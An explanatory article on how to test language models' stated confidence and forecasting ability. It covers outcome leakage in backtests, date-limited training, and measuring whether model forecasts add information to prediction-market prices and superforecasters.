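A tester can compare the number a model states with the numbers people state. A set of sampled answers is more like a survey, so the tester can compare the share of answers naming Canberra with the share of people who name it. Token probability has no direct human counterpart.

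The measurements can also disagree about the same answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models on multiple-choice questions and measured how well token probabilities and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68. Stated confidence was better than token probabilities at predicting whether the model would later show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". It may therefore be closer to a measure of readiness to answer than of the chance of being right.

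Token probability also has a weakness, because it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, changed only that text and kept each model's answers and stated confidence fixed. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for both an answer and a confidence level. The AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. The text before the answer therefore determined which measure looked better, and in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset the reversal was too large to attribute to chance.

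With reasoning models, the token probability of the final answer may be a poor measure of confidence, because the written reasoning has often settled the answer already. Stated confidence is still somewhat informative. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that combining stated confidence with agreement between two sampled answers improved uncertainty estimates much more than having a model reread the reasoning and judge it.

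Another test compares a model's stated confidence with its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has worked out about the patient, also knowing the patient's true condition should not help predict the diagnosis. By one statistical test, it did help for all 16 combinations of model and dataset, though often only slightly, so the stated probabilities had left out something that affected the diagnoses.

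### Comparing a stated probability with sampled continuations

Sune's idea of counting how often an event happens in a model's continuations can be used to test the probabilities a model states. The tester has a base model continue the opening of a news report several hundred times and records the share of continuations in which the event happens. The tester then asks the same model for a numerical probability for the event and compares it with that share.

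In an invented example, a central bank cuts interest rates in 248 of a model's 400 continuations (62%), but the model gives the probability of a cut as 80%. The standard error of the share is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. The probability the model gives is therefore not a measure of how often it would describe a cut.

One event cannot show which number is better. Over many events, both numbers should match the frequency of outcomes, and therefore each other, if the prediction account is right. If the imitation account is right, the stated numbers should match the numbers people state, and the sampled shares should match how often such events happen in people's writing. The tester therefore needs the outcomes and human forecasts as well. An advantage of the sampled share is that people's habit of rounding to the nearest 10% does not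 affect it.

Two forecasting experiments with stories come close to this test. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, collected 100 responses per prompt about events in 2022 from versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021. In GPT-4's stories, Will Smith won the Academy Award for Best Actor all 100 times, and Jessica Chastain won Best Actress 42 times. Both actually won, but the stories failed to predict the Best Picture winner. Direct questions produced much less accurate predictions.

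The inflation figures are more revealing. In some stories, the head of the US central bank reported the past year's inflation. On average, his figures were closer to what consumers had expected in a survey than to actual inflation. The imitation account predicts this, though the evidence covers only one statistic for one year.

Lu (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that models generally forecast worse when asked to write the forecast as a story. On 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 when asked directly and 0.199 when asked to write a script in which two famous forecasters discussed the outcome. The instructions emphasized that the forecasters were never wrong, which may have made the answers in the scripts more overconfident.

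Both experiments used post-trained models, whose samples are a poor guide to probability. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, but correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply.

Changing how the program picks tokens does not solve the problem. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave a small post-trained model a description of a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model assigned "heads" a probability of 67.8%. Extra training aimed at this fault reduced the figure to 4.1%. A model's probabilities can also be wrong in ordinary sentences. In an example from *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), someone draws a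 marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and GPT-4o assigned red a probability of 99.7%.

Base models are a better choice, though still imperfect. When Jang and colleagues gave three of them the same 70/30 task, the models' shares were off by 3 to 15 percentage points. A tester should therefore include some events with known odds to learn how large a gap bad sampling alone can produce.

A model's stories are also not necessarily forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the models of 2023 mostly treated text about the future as fiction or as an alternative version of the present. If so, the share would measure how such stories usually end, and writers may prefer dramatic endings. Opening with a plain news report might reduce this bias, and running the test on routine events with well-known frequencies would help measure it.

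### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that on one group of questions people are right 40% of the time and are 55% sure on average, while a model is right 90% of the time. The imitation account predicts that the model's stated confidence will be 55%, and the prediction account predicts 90%. A model that had learned how hard the questions are for people might give 40%. Under the memorisation account, confidence depends on how familiar the questions are, so it could be high here and stay high after a change that makes the remembered answer wrong.

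One group of questions is not enough, because a model that gives 90% confidence on every question would fit the prediction account perfectly. The tester needs several groups, across which the model's accuracy and people's confidence vary separately.

| Group | Model is right | People are sure (imitation account's prediction) | Prediction account's prediction | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
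| A | 90% | 85% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 90% | 55% | 90% | 68% |
| C | 40% | 85% | 40% | 76% |
| D | 40% | 55% | 40% | 58% |

A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the last column:

Stated confidence = a + b × model accuracy + c × human confidence

Here a is 17 percentage points, b is 0.2 and c is 0.6. For group B, 17 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 55 = 68. If human confidence stays the same, a 50-point increase in the model's accuracy raises its stated confidence by only 10 points. If the model's accuracy stays the same, a 30-point increase in human confidence raises its stated confidence by 18 points. This model's stated confidence therefore depends more on human confidence than on its own accuracy.

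The tester could not have found this out with only groups A and D. Accuracy and human confidence both rise between those two groups, and stated confidence rises by 28 points. Setting b to 0.56 and c to 0 explains the whole rise, but so does setting b to 0 and c to 0.93. An ordinary quiz has much the same problem.

The possible pairs of coefficients have these readings:

| b (model accuracy) | c (human confidence) | Reading |
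|---|---|---|
| Positive | Near 0 | Supports the prediction account, most strongly when b is near 1 and a is near 0 |
| Near 0 | Positive | Supports the imitation account, most strongly when c is near 1 and a is near 0 |
| Positive | Positive | A mixture, or a poor measurement of accuracy |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Confidence follows neither, perhaps because the model gives nearly the same number every time |
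| Negative | Positive | Confidence follows people even though it falls as the model's accuracy rises, which is hard to explain without some form of imitation |
| Positive | Negative | At equal accuracy, the model is surer where people are less sure, which fits neither account |
| Negative or near 0 | Negative, or near 0 if b is negative | Fits neither account, so the tester should look for an error in the data or a missing cause |

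If b is 0.5 and c is 0, the model's confidence follows its accuracy but changes only half as much. If b is 1 and c is 0 but a is 10 points, the model is overconfident by 10 points at every level of accuracy.

A positive c does not prove copying, because an ambiguous question might make people and the model unsure for the same reason, even if the model had learned nothing from how people express doubt. Measured uncertainty alignment has the same limitation. The regression also has no term for memorisation, so the tester should add one that marks whether each question is a familiar version or an altered one.

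### How many questions, and in what words

The model's accuracy in each group is an estimate, and errors in it affect the regression. If the model is right on 90% of a large class of questions, a sample of 40 gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40), or 4.7 percentage points. Asking the same 40 questions again would not reduce this error much, because it comes mainly from which questions the tester happened to choose.

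Noise of this kind makes b too small. With many groups like those in the example, b would be about 21% too low on average with 10 questions per group, and about 5% too low with 50. If accuracy and human confidence are correlated, some of the weight that b loses goes to c, so a small test can make a model look more like an imitator than it is.

Forecasting tests need many questions as well. Lu cites a calculation that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose forecasts contain a lot of random noise beats a perfect forecaster 24% of the time.

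Wording can matter as much as the number of questions. In experiments by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5's answers varied by about 9 percentage points when it was given the same prompt repeatedly at high reasoning effort. Telling it that a particular scoring rule would apply moved its average answers by 6 to 7 points, and moved those of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model, by about 22 points. Telling the four models to use Bayesian reasoning moved their answers by 14 to 27 points.

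In group B of the example, the imitation and prediction accounts are 35 points apart. If rewording the question shifted the result by 7 points, the tester could still tell the accounts apart, but a shift of 27 could make either one look right. The tester should therefore choose several wordings in advance, use all of them with both people and the model, and report the coefficients for each. When Kim and Kang gave models a correct answer, the models' stated confidence also changed with the wording of that answer.

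## Keeping known outcomes out of a forecasting test

A model cannot recall an outcome that has not happened yet, so questions about the future rule out the memorisation account's simplest explanation of a right answer, which is that the model remembered the outcome. But a question about next year's election takes a year to score, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

Many researchers use a backtest instead. They ask about events that have already happened and try to keep the outcomes away from the model. If they fail, the test measures memory but still produces what looks like a forecasting score. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, treat a contaminated forecast as an honest one plus part of the surprise that followed:

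Forecast = honest expectation + γ × L × surprise

L is how strongly the model has memorised the outcome, and γ is how much of that memory reaches the forecast. Both run from 0 to 1. The expected squared error is then

Expected squared error = variance of the surprise × (1 − γL)²

If γL is 0.5, the error is a quarter of what it would be without any memory of the outcome, so even a partial memory can make an ordinary forecaster look excellent.

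Usable questions for backtests are also becoming scarce. A backtest can use only events between a model's training cutoff and the present, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that cutoffs have moved closer to release dates. The remaining questions are mostly short-range.

### How outcomes get in

Developers publish a training cutoff to warn users that answers may be out of date, but it does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, it answered that it knew of none. When they added an instruction giving its cutoff as November, it gave the correct city and date, 15 November. In October the press had already discussed a possible visit, so the model may have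 guessed, and the researchers do not treat the case as proof.

A model's stated cutoff may also cover only pre-training. Developers collect human ratings and other post-training material later, and that material can mention newer events. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, can also reveal news. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, as long as the tester also controls the system prompt.

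Search tools can also leak outcomes into a forecasting test. Even when a search engine excludes pages published after a certain date, older pages can contain later edits, comments or sidebars. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated 14 January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can leak information too. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned an article on how the Electoral College works, a connection that few people would have made before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

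Some testers filter out pages that reveal the outcome. This can inflate the model's score, because the original version of such a page might have suggested the wrong outcome and misled a forecaster at the time. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a fixed archive with reliable dates, using simple word matching or an older ranking model, though the search results may be much less relevant.

The choice of questions can reveal answers even if the model has no information about the events. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a tester in 2025 includes only questions with known answers. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not have been confirmed by 2025, and the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer for similar reasons.

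Questions written from news reports have a similar fault. One question was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues judged that more than 90% of the questions in its dataset were too specific in this way. They trained a small language model from 2021, too old to contain information about the outcomes, to spot such patterns. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for Metaculus and Manifold, it was right 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

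A tester can avoid the first fault by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. The second fault is harder to fix. Adding versions of each question with the opposite answer helps, but the questions are still oddly specific.

### GPT-4 and the Manifold questions

In 2023, dynomight gave GPT-4 5,000 Manifold questions that had closed after 1 January 2022, which was then thought to be the model's training cutoff. The prompt told GPT-4 to answer as an expert superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and to give a probability no matter what the question was. Some questions were useless, such as one that consisted only of the word "stonk", to which GPT-4 gave 50%.

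Events that GPT-4 gave a 20% chance happened about 35% to 40% of the time, and events that it gave an 80% chance happened about 60% to 75% of the time. It was well calibrated on sports and very badly calibrated on personal questions, though the results for separate topics were noisy. A commenter, tenthkrige, judged from the graphs that the average Brier score was barely below 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. These results come from one early model and one prompt, so they are weak evidence about current models.

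Another commenter, dschwarz, asked whether knowledge of later events might explain why GPT-4 did better on politics than on science. GPT-4 sometimes seemed to know about major events after its training window, presumably because of post-training. dynomight had no way to check, but suggested that leakage should improve resolution more than calibration. GPT-4 was much better calibrated on politics than on science but had only slightly better resolution, which seemed to count against a leak.

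The suggestion works for a model that is already well calibrated. Suppose half of all events happen and a model gives every event a 50% chance. If it then learns 10% of the outcomes and gives those events 0% or 100% to match, its calibration stays perfect and its resolution rises by 0.025.

It can fail for an overconfident model. Suppose that a model gives every event either 80% or 20%, and is on the right side of 50% only 60% of the time. Suppose also that a leak puts it on the right side for the affected questions, but that it still writes 80% or 20%. These invented figures use the Brier terms defined earlier:

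| Share of outcomes leaked | Forecasts on the right side | Calibration term (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.280 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.256 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.160 |

With a 10% leak, the calibration term improves by 0.014 and resolution by only 0.010. Remembering outcomes makes more of the confident answers correct, which hides the overconfidence. GPT-4 was overconfident in roughly this way, so the pattern dynomight found is compatible with a small leak. A better test compares models with different cutoffs on the same questions, which removes differences in difficulty between subjects.

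### Telling a model to forget

If a model could ignore what it had learned after a given date, testers could use decades of past events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether telling models to do this works. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the nine models' cutoffs, so every model could have seen the answers, and 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups.

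The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between them overall. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy press coverage of elections and wars makes their outcomes harder to suppress.

The later questions were not much harder. Metaculus users' early forecasts had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 0.11 comes from prompts with or without the instruction. But even with the instruction, the gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models, several times the human difference of 0.011.

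Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Reasoning models still had a gap of 0.097, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning did not refer to anything after the permitted date. A tester therefore cannot rule out that a forecast used later information just by reading the reasoning.

The most convincing result comes from questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek had the better Brier score on these, 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against 0.23. Each model's scores also worsened suddenly at its own cutoff, which a general rise in difficulty cannot explain. DeepSeek may have benefited from background reports as well as from the outcomes themselves, but the instruction ruled out both, so using either would be a failure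 to forget.

### Checks from economics and finance

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) try to separate a model's knowledge of outcomes from its background knowledge. In one prompt, they tell the model that today is 15 May 2005, give it US growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, and ask for the rate a year later. They tell it to use no other knowledge from after 15 May 2002. They collect many forecasts, then ask again with the same statistics but a stated date long after the model's release. A model that follows the instruction should give the same spread of forecasts both times.

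A second test lets the model use knowledge up to the original forecast date. If the model passed the first test but its forecasts now change with the date, it is probably using background about that period, such as what officials were saying. That would still distort a backtest, because a model has less background on the present than on a well-documented past year.

None of the models passed either test. Reading their explanations would not have been enough to detect the problem. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, cited only the central bank's behaviour in the 1990s and correctly forecast a rate of 5%. A forecaster who did not know the outcome could have reached 5% by the same reasoning, so one correct forecast does not show that a model used a memorised outcome. The tests therefore compare whole sets of forecasts. A model can also fail without having used a memorised outcome, because its forecasts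 might assume that a distant future economy will behave differently, and passing does not guarantee that there is no bias.

Gao and colleagues measure memory directly. They give Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a cutoff of December 2023, only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. The model must say whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is

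LAP = P(up) + P(down)

In July 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by roughly 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker and the date, the model assigned "up" a token probability of about 0.9999. Across 7,806 such queries about 2024, after the model's cutoff, lookahead propensity (LAP) stayed below 0.0001.

The researchers then asked the model to judge from 91,357 headlines whether news was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They tested whether these judgements predicted the next day's return better when recall was high:

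Return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (LAP × forecast)

A positive β₃ suggests that the model's memory is affecting its forecasts. On average, returns were 0.21 percentage points higher when the judgement was good than when it was neutral. That difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third, with each increase of one standard deviation in LAP. In a second experiment, on companies' investment plans, the equivalent increase was about 12%.

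Headlines might also predict returns better on days with heavy press coverage, which are the days a model is likely to remember. Gao and colleagues point out that β₃ was no longer significant after the cutoff. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because LAP was then almost zero for every company and so hardly varied. Their better evidence is that the recall answers predicted returns without any headline, but only where LAP was high. The test shows whether memory affects the forecasts, but it does not give a corrected score.

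### Models that have never read about the outcome

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before a given date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. Training each model took around 2,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. For post-training, a modern model turned each year's documents into questions and answers, and a program rejected any that used words not found in the source document, apart from common connecting words.

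These models make it possible to measure how much a model benefits from training on text written after the headlines it judges. For each of 61,290 headlines, Yan and colleagues compared the judgement of the previous year's model with that of the 2024 model. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, rose from 3.20 with the earlier models to 3.65 with the 2024 model. An increase of one standard deviation in the part of the 2024 model's judgement that the earlier model lacked predicted an extra return of 0.264 percentage points. The models have the same size and design, so scale cannot explain the gain.

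The reported DatedGPT models have weak general ability. They scored between 23% and 24% on MMLU, which has four options per question, so they did no better than guessing. Such a model can sort headlines into good and bad, but a tester could not expect it to reason well about an election.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. They describe the loss of performance from avoiding leakage as very small, but their results show a larger loss. Their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and basic knowledge, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of the same size with no date limit. On easy school science questions, their model scored 54.4% and Gemma scored 81.8%. The date limit may not be the only cause of the gap, since the two models also differ in training data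 and methods.

In their own financial test, Kelly and colleagues used the model's internal numerical representations of news articles to choose shares, rather than asking it for forecasts. The date-limited versions did about as well as those trained on the whole period, so future text did not help. When Yan and colleagues asked the same family of models to judge headlines, the version trained on future text did better. Leakage therefore matters more for some uses of a model than for others.

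Historical models go back much further, which gives testers decades of outcomes to ask about:

| Model | Training text ends | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Several versions, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

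The smallest models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are cheap to train. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-1914 at $1,440, for 90 hours on eight A100 chips. At the same rate of $2 per chip-hour, one DatedGPT model would cost about $4,000 and all twelve about $48,000. GPT-1914 reproduces the style of its period well, but its text is less coherent than GPT-4o's. For larger models, the supply of old text becomes a problem. The Zurich team behind Ranke-4B writes in Broadstreet's *History LLMs* that the aims of such work include forecasting elections and reconstructing what people in the past believed.

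Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that clean old text is hard to obtain. Scanning software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. They also trained a model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. Talkie did worse than this model on average, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap.

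Leaks still occurred. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed, and the 13-billion-weight version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern post-training is another risk. Levine and colleagues used two versions of Claude to improve Talkie's conversation, and they accept that this shaped its behaviour in modern ways.

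*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traced two leaks of later information in TypewriterLM to library records. In one, the model's answer concerned the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. A library may date every volume of a journal by the year the series began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter.

To look for more leaks, researchers asked several historical models about 1,744 events, some before and some after each model's cutoff. Under a strict standard, the models explained at most 0.1% of the later events. But the post-trained Talkie explained only 34.5% of events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM explained only 6.2%. A model that can't recall most of what it was trained on may also hold leaked facts that these questions don't reveal.

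*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, shows how much knowledge a model can lack when its training text is limited by date. On questions about historical periods, the post-trained Talkie scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 flash scored 98.2. A poor forecast from Talkie may be due to bad transcription or missing knowledge, so it would be weak evidence about whether larger models forecast by imitation.

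Levine and colleagues have begun by giving Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measuring surprise, or how improbable the text was under the model. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is useful evidence that the cutoff mostly holds. Surprise is a much weaker measure of forecasting, because unfamiliar words can make a description improbable even when the event itself was easy to foresee.

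### A checklist for a prospective test

A prospective test asks about events that have not happened yet. Some researchers already run such tests, including in economics, where *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates models' estimates of economic indicators in real time. A tester planning one should do the following:

1. Write the questions before anyone can know the answers, and include routine events that may well not happen. Set a date by which every possible answer can be confirmed.
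2. Fix the resolution rules at the same time. Name the source that will decide each question, say what happens if the source changes or disappears, and choose a person to settle disputes. In one project that used an AI search tool to decide outcomes, 1% to 5% of the decisions were wrong.
3. Record the exact model version, system prompt, wording, settings and number of repeated answers. If the developer updates the model during the test, treat the new version as a separate forecaster.
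4. Lock the forecasts before the outcome could leak. Publishing a hash of the forecast file proves later that nobody changed it, without revealing the forecasts in advance.
5. Log every search, with its time, its results and a saved copy of each page the model opened. Note any market price or human forecast among them, because a model that copies the crowd can match its accuracy.
6. Collect human forecasts at the same moment and from the same information.
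7. Decide beforehand how to treat cancelled questions and missing answers, then report every question asked.
8. Repeat the test in separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new questions. One election can affect hundreds of outcomes, so a model that bets everything on the right winner may beat a better calibrated one in a single round.

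## Measuring whether forecasts add anything to human forecasts

A model can forecast an event accurately without knowing much about it if it can see what people expect. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 70 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 70%. A model that reads this price and writes "70%" will be as accurate as the market, but only because it copied the traders' forecast.

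This happened on ForecastBench, a public test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks, the institute poses 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. A program generates half of them, called "dataset questions", from records such as share prices and counts of riots. The other half, called "market questions", come from Metaculus, Manifold and similar sites, including Polymarket, where people bet real money. On the main leaderboard, the prompt for a market question includes the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due.

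In autumn 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model on the market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it was mostly copying the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point.

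To test whether a model's forecasts contain information the traders don't have, a tester can withhold the market price from the model, subtract the price's score from the model's, or estimate how much weight to give the model's forecast when combining it with the price.

### Withholding the price

ForecastBench has a second leaderboard for models that get no price and no tools. A model that can search the web may look up the price even if the prompt leaves it out.

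Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, blocked the largest prediction-market sites. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, sends out several agents to search the news separately, and a supervising agent then tries to settle their disagreements. They compared versions with and without the price on the market questions in an early ForecastBench set:

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
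|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with the price only | 0.103 |
| The price itself | 0.096 |
| Agents with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Agents with search and the price | 0.075 |

Seeing the market price improved the forecasts of the model that could not search, but that model would have done better by copying the price. The agents that could search did better than the price without seeing it. This was a backtest, and the researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Removing the forecasts they suspected of being affected barely changed the score. They also ran the system on live markets in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.100, better than the market's 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show that the system forecasts better than the market.

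*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on events after 1 July 2026 and blocked the agents from seeing prediction-market pages. On 54 questions that Polymarket had priced, every model was less accurate than the market when it couldn't search. With search, the leading agents matched the market, and three scored slightly above it.

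Even with the markets' own sites blocked, a newspaper article that quotes the odds or reports a general expectation could still reveal what the crowd thinks. Wang and colleagues found that one recurring error was following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong.

### Weighing a forecast against the price

ForecastBench already compares forecasts on market questions with the market price, by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's score on the same questions. A forecaster that copies the latest price therefore gets exactly zero. This allows a rough comparison between forecasters who answered different questions. But it can miss useful information, because a model's forecasts may be less accurate than the market overall and still contain some information that the price doesn't reflect.

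Regression can detect this. The tester combines the two forecasts,

Combined forecast = price + w × (model − price)

and finds the weight w that gives the lowest Brier score. At w = 0 the best policy is to ignore the model, and at w = 1 it is to ignore the price. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the answer. Let M be the average of (model − price) × (price − outcome), and let A be the average of (model − price)². Then

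w = −M / A

Reduction in Brier score = M² / A

M is negative when the model's forecasts tend to differ from the market price in the direction of the actual outcome. Even large differences add nothing to the market's forecast if they are unrelated to its errors.

Here is an invented example with 40 events:

| Events | Price | Model | Number that happened | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 95% | 8 | 80% |
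| 10 | 70% | 45% | 6 | 60% |
| 10 | 30% | 55% | 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 30% | 5% | 2 | 20% |

The price has a Brier score of 0.210, and the model's is worse, at 0.2225. But events happen more often than the price implies when the model is above the price, and less often when it is below. The model differs from the price by 25 percentage points, when a difference of 10 would have been right. M is −0.025 and A is 0.0625, so w is 0.4, and the combined forecast has a Brier score of 0.200.

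A second model that copies the price would have a Brier score of 0.210 and rank above the first model on a leaderboard. It would add no information to the price, and the regression could not estimate a weight for it because A would always be zero.

Forty questions would not be enough to establish this result. The standard error of w is roughly the square root of 0.200 / (40 × 0.0625), or 0.28, so the estimate could easily be 0.4 even if the true weight were zero. A tester would need about 160 questions like these for an 80% chance of detecting a true weight of 0.4.

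The tester should choose the weight on one set of questions and measure the gain on another, since a weight always looks good on the questions used to choose it. Before choosing the weight, the tester should also correct the market's prices for any consistent bias. If the prices are too close to 50%, a model could get a positive weight by copying them and moving each one slightly further from 50%, without adding any information about the events.

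Tiwari and colleagues took both precautions. They gave four open models 4,974 questions without search or outside forecasts. For each question, they had an outside forecast from a market, a human crowd or, for about a tenth of the questions, a statistical model. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the corrected outside forecasts at 0.0757. Adding the models to the outside forecasts still lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.4%. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was similar, but the researchers could not rule out that it was zero.

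Adding the models' forecasts lowered the Brier score by 0.0037 on Manifold but by only 0.0004 on Polymarket, and chance could explain the Polymarket reduction. The models' combined weight was about 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Models may have less to add to busy markets, although the researchers did not measure this directly.

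They also repeated the test with the outside forecast in the prompt. The models' Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the most they could add to the outside forecast fell by about half. The correlation between the models' forecasts and the outside forecast rose from 0.60 to 0.84. Including an outside forecast in the prompt can therefore make a model look like a better forecaster while making it less useful to someone who already has that forecast.

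Stronger systems can add more. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 forecasts about heavily traded markets. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. The best combination of the two gave the system a third of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either alone. The forecasts covered only 322 markets at five dates each, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 separate questions would. On the much smaller ForecastBench set, the best combination gave the system 87% of the weight, but the uncertainty range was 42% to 100%.

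### Comparisons with the best human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several language models that receive up-to-date news. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

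The test of equal accuracy between Cassi and the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, meaning that if they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A high p-value does not prove equal accuracy, since a small or noisy sample can also produce one. The institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

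It last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it has to compare people and current models by statistically adjusting for the difficulty of the different questions they answered. This adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and the rankings may change as more questions resolve.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) talked to people at the institute and still cited the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November.

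Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it. If the professionals gave the outcome 50%, a 0.26-point deficit means the bots gave it about 49.9%.

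The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. The result also depends heavily on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

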